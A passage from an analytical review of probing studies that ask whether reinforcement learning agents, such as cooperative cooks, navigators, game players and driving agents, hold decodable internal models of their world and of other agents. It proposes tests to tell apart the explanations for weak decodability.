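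The agent's speed also seemed to affect whether it modelled its partner at all. In the main experiments, the agent waited two steps between actions. When Mon-Williams and colleagues made it faster, it learned a policy that ignored its partner, presumably because it could do most of the work alone. This fits optimal control theory, in which a hidden fact is worth remembering only if it can change the best action.

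Performance differed most in another experiment, where agents sensed only their own position and direction and what they were holding. The partner only prepared ingredients, and its skill depended on how often it acted at random. With new partners, agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for agents without a memory.

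Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that the blind agents developed internal models of their partners, but they report no probe results for this experiment. A blind cook without a memory can't keep track of whether it has already filled the pot, so its low score is weak evidence about whether agents model their partners. The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more relevant, but practice with erratic partners could teach an agent to cope with a disorderly kitchen without teaching it to tell partners apart.

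### What another agent can see

Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted an experiment in which a subordinate chimpanzee got more food when a dominant one couldn't see it. In their grid world, the learning agent gains 1,000 points if it eats food that a dominant agent can't see, and loses 1,000 if the dominant agent can see it. The best of four versions took the food 93% of the time when this was safe and left it alone 99% of the time when it wasn't. In three of the four versions, a linear decoder could reliably predict from the agent's activations whether the dominant agent saw the food. This information became easier to decode in successive layers, up to around the recurrent memory.

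The agent needs only geometry for this, not a representation of another mind. The dominant agent never moves, and it sees everything within the 180 degrees in front of it. The task would be the same if a statue took its place and eating food in front of the statue carried a 1,000-point penalty. The agent's decision to approach or avoid the food also reveals the decoded fact, so the finding doesn't meet Li and colleagues' condition for an "emergent" model. Labash and colleagues call the ability "level 0" perspective taking, because their agents needed thousands of episodes of training on the task, whereas chimpanzees and children can pass such tests without training.

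### Larger games

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) studied much more capable agents in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag, in which two teams try to steal each other's flag and carry it home. Each agent saw only its own view of the game, and the maps varied from game to game. Its teammate and opponents came from the population, so it couldn't rely on one partner's habits. The agents won more often than strong human players did, and could also cooperate with human teammates. Training included extra tasks that involved changing pixels and predicting rewards, but none that involved modelling other players.

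Jaderberg and colleagues used linear probes to test for 200 yes-or-no facts about the game, such as whether the agent had seen its teammate recently. The probes could decode facts about flags earlier in training than facts about the teammate's situation. After 45,000 games, information about whether the teammate was carrying the flag was spread over many neurons. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron was active when the teammate was carrying the flag and inactive otherwise.

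That neuron tracks what a teammate is doing now, not what it intends or believes. The agent may not even have to watch its teammate to detect this, because the screen displays the flag's status. In a team of two, if someone on the agent's side has the flag and the agent doesn't, the teammate must have it.

The agents also had limited ability to adapt to opponents. Two professional games testers practised against them on one fixed map, learned their preferred routes, and after six hours could win consistently by avoiding those routes. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of games.

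In card games, the main hidden fact about an opponent is its hand. Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, trained an agent to play Indian Rummy, first by imitating a stronger program and then by reinforcement learning against two simple ones. Mohan then used a linear probe of the agent's activations to predict the opponent's 13 cards. The probe's top 13 predictions included 47.2% of them, or 6.1 cards. A card-counting baseline, which treated every card not known to be elsewhere as equally likely, identified 37.3%, or 4.8 cards. Mohan concludes that the agent models its opponent's hand.

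The baseline is too weak to support this. In rummy, players can pick up cards that others have discarded, and everyone sees them do it. If the opponent picks up a card and keeps it, the card is certainly in its hand, but the baseline gives it no more weight than any other unseen card. The baseline's score implies that there were about 35 candidates on average. Suppose that three of the opponent's cards are publicly known in this way. Someone who named those three and guessed the other ten at random would find

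3 + 10 × (10/32) ≈ 6.1

cards, which is as many as the probe found. The agent's input includes a list of the opponent's pick-ups, so a probe that merely read this list could beat the baseline. A probe of the raw input or of an untrained network would help to settle whether the agent infers anything more.

### Other drivers

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, compared probes of their agents' networks with probes of the raw input. One of their agents learned to drive by reinforcement learning in simulated traffic, alongside copies of itself. The probes predicted which of 64 squares in the area around the car another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. Probes of the network predicted this better than probes of its input, so the network had made other vehicles' future positions easier to decode.

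However, this advantage over the raw input shrank as the agent's driving improved, especially for predictions further ahead. When Jeon and colleagues increased the training set from 100 traffic scenes to 10,000, the share of trips that reached their goal rose from 49% to 99%, and the rate of collisions between vehicles fell from 9% to 2%. They suggest that the better driver concentrated more on its own plan. They also found that other vehicles were easier to predict from the raw input in this agent's traffic than in the traffic of an agent trained by imitation. Cars that learn together may become predictable to one another, so each would have less to work out about the others.

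In the remaining collisions, the network often represented the danger late. The probe's signal for nearby vehicles rose clearly only in the last second before impact, although there were too few crashes to be sure of the pattern.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the network's representation of another vehicle, for example so that the vehicle appeared to be heading into the agent's path. The agent's own plan, decoded by a second probe, changed in 37 of 58 cases. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that an agent uses its predictions about others. But the main results don't include random edits of the same size, and a change in a decoded plan is weaker evidence than a change in how the car drives.

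### Testing for a belief

None of these probing experiments required an agent to distinguish what is true from what another agent believes. A small change to Labash and colleagues' grid world would add this requirement. The dominant agent could see the food, turn away while the food moved, and then guard the old position. The learning agent would have to reach the food's new position while avoiding the old one. If it represented the dominant agent's belief, a probe should decode both the food's actual position and the believed one from its memory, including in arrangements not seen in training. Editing only the believed position should then change which square the learning agent avoids, but not where it looks for food.

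## Which capable agents show little decodable state, and why?

If thorough probing of a capable agent found no trace of the facts that matter to its task, that would refute the claim that every capable agent tracks them. Several agents look like candidates. Some can see whatever they need when they need it, and others were trained in a world that never changes, so they have nothing to keep track of. In a few cases, the probe may have targeted the wrong thing.

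### Navigators with a camera

Wijmans and colleagues repeated their map decoding on an agent that navigates almost perfectly with a depth camera, which measures the distance to the surfaces in view. As with the blind agents, they used a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory and an untrained network as the control.

| Measure | Trained agent | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between predicted and true plans | 40.1% | 42.9% |
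| Accuracy, averaged over free and blocked squares | 61.8% | 53.1% |

By the first measure, training made the map slightly harder to decode. By the second, it made the map easier to decode.

The measures can disagree because overlap gives no credit for blocked squares that the decoder labels correctly. Suppose that 43 of 100 squares are free. A decoder that has no information and calls every square free has an overlap of 43%. It is right about all the free squares and none of the blocked ones, so its average accuracy is 50%. A second decoder finds 26 of the 43 free squares and wrongly calls 21 of the 57 blocked squares free. Its overlap is 26/64, or 41%, but its average accuracy is 62%. The second decoder therefore has some information about the house, even though its overlap is lower.

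Overlap also depends on how readily the decoder labels a square as free. In training their decoder, Wijmans and colleagues weighted mistakes on blocked squares three times as heavily as mistakes on free ones, and a different ratio could have changed the overlap even if the agent's memory stayed the same. The average accuracy is probably the better guide, and it suggests that the untrained network's memory was nearly useless to the decoder and that the trained agent's memory contained a little information about the layout.

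Wijmans and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether sighted agents build maps. They couldn't use the memory transplant to test this instead, because a sighted agent's first trip is already so efficient that a second agent would have almost no room to improve. They also point out that a sighted agent might store only a sparse map, such as a network of connected places, and get the details from its camera. A decoder that has to label every square could easily miss such a map.

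They conjecture that agents learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution, and that blindness removed the easier solutions. Dwivedi and colleagues found some evidence consistent with this. To isolate what the camera contributed in their coordinate-seeking agents, they replaced the target sensor's readings with noise. The agent that reached 92.5% of its targets used a fixed image network pretrained on photographs, and navigation training did not make free space easier to decode from its memory. The agent that reached 87.8% had to learn to process images from scratch, and training did make the space straight ahead easier to decode. Training on reward may therefore add this information only when the input doesn't already supply it in a convenient form, though two agents are a small sample.

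Janny and colleagues decoded a good local map from a sighted robot, but didn't compare the result with one from an untrained network. A more direct test would be to train agents with cameras of different ranges and score each decoded map only on squares that the agent saw earlier and can't see now. If a good camera makes a stored map unnecessary, maps decoded from agents with longer-range cameras should be less accurate on those squares.

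### Brooks and the machines without models

Brooks's 1991 argument predicts results like these. According to *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical survey that shares its main title with Brooks's paper, he was objecting to the assumption in traditional AI that a robot needs an objective model of the world, made up of separate entities that it identifies and tracks over time. Such a model can go out of date, a problem that a robot avoids by reacting directly to the world.

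Critics often took this to mean that a robot should have no representations at all, as Brooks later complained. *Brooks*, a set of University at Buffalo lecture notes on the paper, interprets it as a claim about only the bulk of an intelligent system, which might leave room for representation in language, problem solving and memory. The notes also raise the objection that memory, reasoning and taking advice all require concepts, and therefore representations.

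Researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated organisms, have produced many systems that seem to support Brooks's view. Virgo and colleagues cite work by Valentino Braitenberg and Randall Beer as examples of systems with "apparently no model in sight". One of Braitenberg's imaginary vehicles has two light sensors, each wired to the motor on the opposite side. When a lamp is to the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. Beer evolved a simulated agent, controlled by a small neural network, that caught falling circles and avoided falling diamonds.

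Virgo and colleagues reconcile such systems with their theorem by noting that the beliefs an observer attributes to them may be trivial. Brooks could accept this, since he said that representations exist "only in the eye or mind of the observer". The two sides therefore differ mostly over whether to call the beliefs attributed to the vehicle a model. One can decode the lamp's direction from the vehicle's motor speeds, so the vehicle isn't evidence against decodable state. But one can decode it just as easily from the sensors, so the wiring hasn't made the direction any easier to decode.

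Reacting directly to sensor readings stops working when the sensors can't detect the important fact. *Contact-Consistent Learning of Persistent Route Memory for Blind Legged Navigation* (2026) tested this with simulated walking robots that sense obstacles only by touch. A robot comes to a junction, finds one branch blocked, and must choose the other branch when it returns. Two controllers without memory of the route chose correctly in 5% and 8% of trials, and neither escaped from dead ends that took several moves to leave. A controller with a short window of recent history chose correctly at the junction 86% of the time but escaped the dead ends 20% of the time. A controller with recurrent memory did better on both, at 93% for the junction and 57% for the dead ends.

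These results measure performance, not decodability, but they show the limits of Brooks's advice. A robot with no memory can walk very well and still be hopeless at navigating, so whether it counts as a counterexample depends on the task being tested.

### Reaching every target with no map

The Bug algorithms, which Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov introduced in 1987, are simple rules for navigating with only a position sensor. The agent heads straight for the target until it hits a wall, follows the wall until it gets around the obstacle, and heads for the target again. The hard part is deciding whether to turn left or right at the wall.

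Wijmans and colleagues gave a Bug agent an oracle that always supplied the better direction. The Bug agent reached 100% of its targets and the blind agent reached 95.1%, but the Bug agent's path efficiency was lower, at 46% compared with 62.9%. If the shortest route is 10 metres, 46% efficiency means walking almost 22 metres. On its successful trips, the blind agent's efficiency was about 66%, which means walking about 15 metres.

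An agent therefore doesn't need a map to reach the target, but it may need one to get there efficiently. If success rate defines a capable navigator, this agent is a counterexample to the claim that capable navigators contain maps. The counterexample is weaker than it looks, because the oracle must know the floor plan to give good advice. The system as a whole still contains a map, held outside the agent, which receives one bit of it at each wall.

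The Bug agent also has to track whether it is following a wall and on which side. Probes would decode this information but not the floor plan.

### The agent that knew one house

Wijmans and colleagues also trained blind agents in a single house each, using three different houses. These agents received their position in coordinates fixed to the house, while the main agents measured theirs from where they started. They learned to take almost perfect routes, with a path efficiency of 99%, but never reached the target in a new house.

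There are no probe results for these agents. A map probe wouldn't make sense because the floor plan never varies, so a decoder could output the correct plan every time without using the agent's memory. The plan has zero entropy, so no memory can carry information about it in Shannon's sense.

The layout is in the weights instead. An observer could recover a rough floor plan by asking the agent to go between many pairs of places and noting its first move each time. If the first move doesn't point at the target, there is probably a wall in the way. Richens and colleagues recover transition probabilities from an agent's choices in much the same way. Like the team members that always expected a partner at the same landmark, the agent has learned a fact that never changed during training.

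The agent failed completely in other houses partly because the same coordinates refer to different places there, so everything it had learned about them was wrong. Whether it counts as capable depends on how wide a range of situations is considered. It navigated one house almost perfectly and needed no memory of that house to do so.

### Atari agents that discard the screen

An Atari console keeps a game's state in 128 bytes of memory. In *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*, Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) used the source code of 22 games to identify which bytes record the score, the positions of players, balls and enemies, and similar facts. They mainly studied how a system could learn such facts without reward, but they also probed agents trained for 50 million steps with PPO, a widely used model-free algorithm.

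The probes were linear and took as input the 256 features from which each agent computes its next move and value estimate. The table gives F1 scores, from 0 to 1. The last column shows the scores of a network trained on the true state, which indicates how well a network of this type could do.

| Game | Agent's score in the game | Trained agent | Untrained network | Trained on the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
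| Pong | 21 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Boxing | 93 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.87 |
| Breakout | 580 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Tennis | −4 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Mean of all 22 games | | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

Probes did worse on the trained agents than on the untrained networks in 20 of the 22 games. Some of these agents hadn't learned their games, but leaving out the five with game scores of zero or less barely changes the result. Across the other 17 games, the mean probe score is 0.26 for the trained agents and 0.35 for the untrained networks.

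Pong is the clearest case. A perfect score of 21 means winning every point, which an agent can't do without using the ball's position, yet the probe could hardly decode that position. The probe's task was probably too exact, because it had to choose among 256 possible values for each byte, and an off-by-one prediction counted as wrong. To play Pong, an agent mostly needs the ball's approximate height relative to its paddle. The probe also used the last layer before the output, where the features only have to determine the agent's moves and its value estimate. The ball's position may well be easy to decode from an earlier layer.

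The Montezuma's Revenge agent never scored a point, so it can't have lost information by learning to play well without it. Without any reward, the right value estimate was always zero, and training may have made the agent's features less distinct. If so, some of the loss in the other games could also be a side effect of training rather than a sign of what good play requires. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary and say they need investigation with other policies and models.

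The Tennis agent showed the opposite pattern. It lost slightly more points than it won, but probes could decode more of the state from its features than from those of any other agent in the study.

### What a policy can afford to forget

Many agents have one network, or part of a network, that chooses actions and another that estimates values. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, examined what each stores when the two share no features. Their example is an assembly-line inspector who accepts good parts and rejects defective ones.

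To act perfectly, the inspector needs only two internal states, one for "accept" and one for "reject". The current state doesn't help predict the next one, because a good part may be followed by either kind. To estimate value, the inspector needs to know how many parts are left. If each correct decision earns 1 point and there is no discounting, a perfect inspector with seven parts left has a value of 7, whether or not the current part is defective. Likewise, the policy in the T-maze needed the cue, while the value estimate needed the position.

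Garcin and colleagues then trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels vary. The table shows how the estimated information in each network's features changed when the two networks were separated.

| Information about | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the current state | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive states | +23% | −48% |
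| Whether two states are successive | −96% | +324% |

The policy network lost almost all the information that links one state to the next, and the agents performed better. They even beat agents with shared features and four times as many parameters. If the last two kinds of information were both at their maximum, the features would predict their own next value as well as the full state does. This is one of the two conditions for an information state, but Garcin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the sum of these two measures and performance.

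There is also a reason why forgetting might help. They prove that the gap between an agent's average return on its training levels and on new ones is at most

*D* × √(2*I* / *n*)

where *D* is the width of the range of possible returns, *n* is the number of training levels, and *I* is the information that the policy's features carry about the level. With 200 levels, features that identify the level exactly carry 5.3 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), and the bound is 23% of the range. At 1 nat, it is 10%. This is only an upper limit, so a policy that stores more won't necessarily generalise worse, and a navigator in a new house has to store something about the layout.

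The results also show that a probing study can miss information if it tests only one of an agent's networks. Probing only the policy network would suggest that the agent had almost no record of how states follow one another, while the value network had a great deal. But PPO uses its value network only during training. The trained policy chooses every action without it, so the finished controller does not need what the value network stores.

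The table's 37% rise in the policy network's information about value is misleading, because the share of the available information that the network extracted did not change significantly. The separated agents had collected different experience, in which the observations contained more information about value.

### Storing the past in the world

An agent can also store memory in its environment. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines an "artifact" as an observation that guarantees a particular earlier observation occurred. Its example is a reader who folds the corner of a page. Seeing the fold later proves that the reader was once at that page with the corner unfolded, so the reader doesn't need to remember the page number. The paper proves that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be dropped from that history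 without losing information about the next observation.

In the experiments, agents had to find a fixed goal in a 13 × 13 grid whose cells differed only in faint patterns of noise. Some agents could see a path marking the shortest route. With 16 adjustable weights per action, these agents earned more reward than agents that had 64 weights per action but saw no path.

A path drawn by the designers contains facts that the agent never discovered, so it is more like a signpost than a memory. Martin and colleagues therefore also tested a path that formed as the agent moved, and they report that agents benefited from this too. However, some of the fixed paths did not reduce the capacity an agent needed. They measured capacity by counting weights and did not probe what the agents stored, so the study shows that the environment can stand in for part of an agent, but it does not show that decodable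 state disappears when this happens.

A small change to the T-maze shows what could happen to a probe. Make the corridor two squares wide, and let the agent see which side it is on. It can walk along the upper side if the cue was "up" and along the lower side if the cue was "down". At the junction, its own position tells it which way to turn, so it can play perfectly with no internal memory. A probe of the network would still decode the cue, but so would a probe of the current observation. Anyone who subtracted the second result from the first would find that the network had remembered nothing, and would be right. (The agent that repeats a symbol by copying its own last action uses the same trick.)

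### Telling the explanations apart

Weak decodability can thus have at least five causes, and each would lead to a different result if researchers changed the task or the probe.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it | Cases that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observation supplies the state | Hide part of the observation for a while | The agent fails, but agents trained with such gaps have more decodable state | Sighted navigators, Braitenberg's vehicle |
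| The task needs only a coarse partition | Probe for distinctions that change the best action | The probe finds these but not finer details | Procgen policies, the Bug agent |
| The probe has the wrong target or format | Probe other layers and rougher variables, in untrained networks too | Training turns out to have added information | Pong, Boxing |
| The environment holds the memory | Erase the agent's traces, or move it | The agent fails although its network is intact | Agents that follow a trail |
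| The solution fits a narrow set of situations | Change the layout, the partner or the coordinates | The agent fails at once | The one-house agent |

A single study could run all five tests on the same agent. The sighted navigator would suit this because it is excellent at its task and researchers already have a decoder for it. They could black out the camera for a few seconds at a time, both in the finished agent and in new agents trained with the blackouts. They could also probe for something simpler than the floor plan, such as which doorways the agent has already tried. If a well-controlled probe still could not decode this, but the agent avoided those doorways with its camera off, the result would be strong evidence against the claim.

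None of the cases so far has reached that point. In Pong, a probe failed on an agent that played perfectly, but the probe was linear, read a single layer and had to recover exact values. The decoder used on the sighted navigators was more powerful, but it gave contradictory results for one type of map. For these agents, the first explanation in the table is plausible but untested. The loss of information in Montezuma's Revenge remains unexplained, but it is weak evidence about capable agents.

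Allchin's agents did well on two hidden automata without a decodable state, and these may be the hardest cases to dismiss. But Allchin's threshold allows an agent to fall as much as 15% short of the optimum. Such an agent may get by with a cruder summary than an optimal controller needs, and a probe for the automaton's exact state could miss it.
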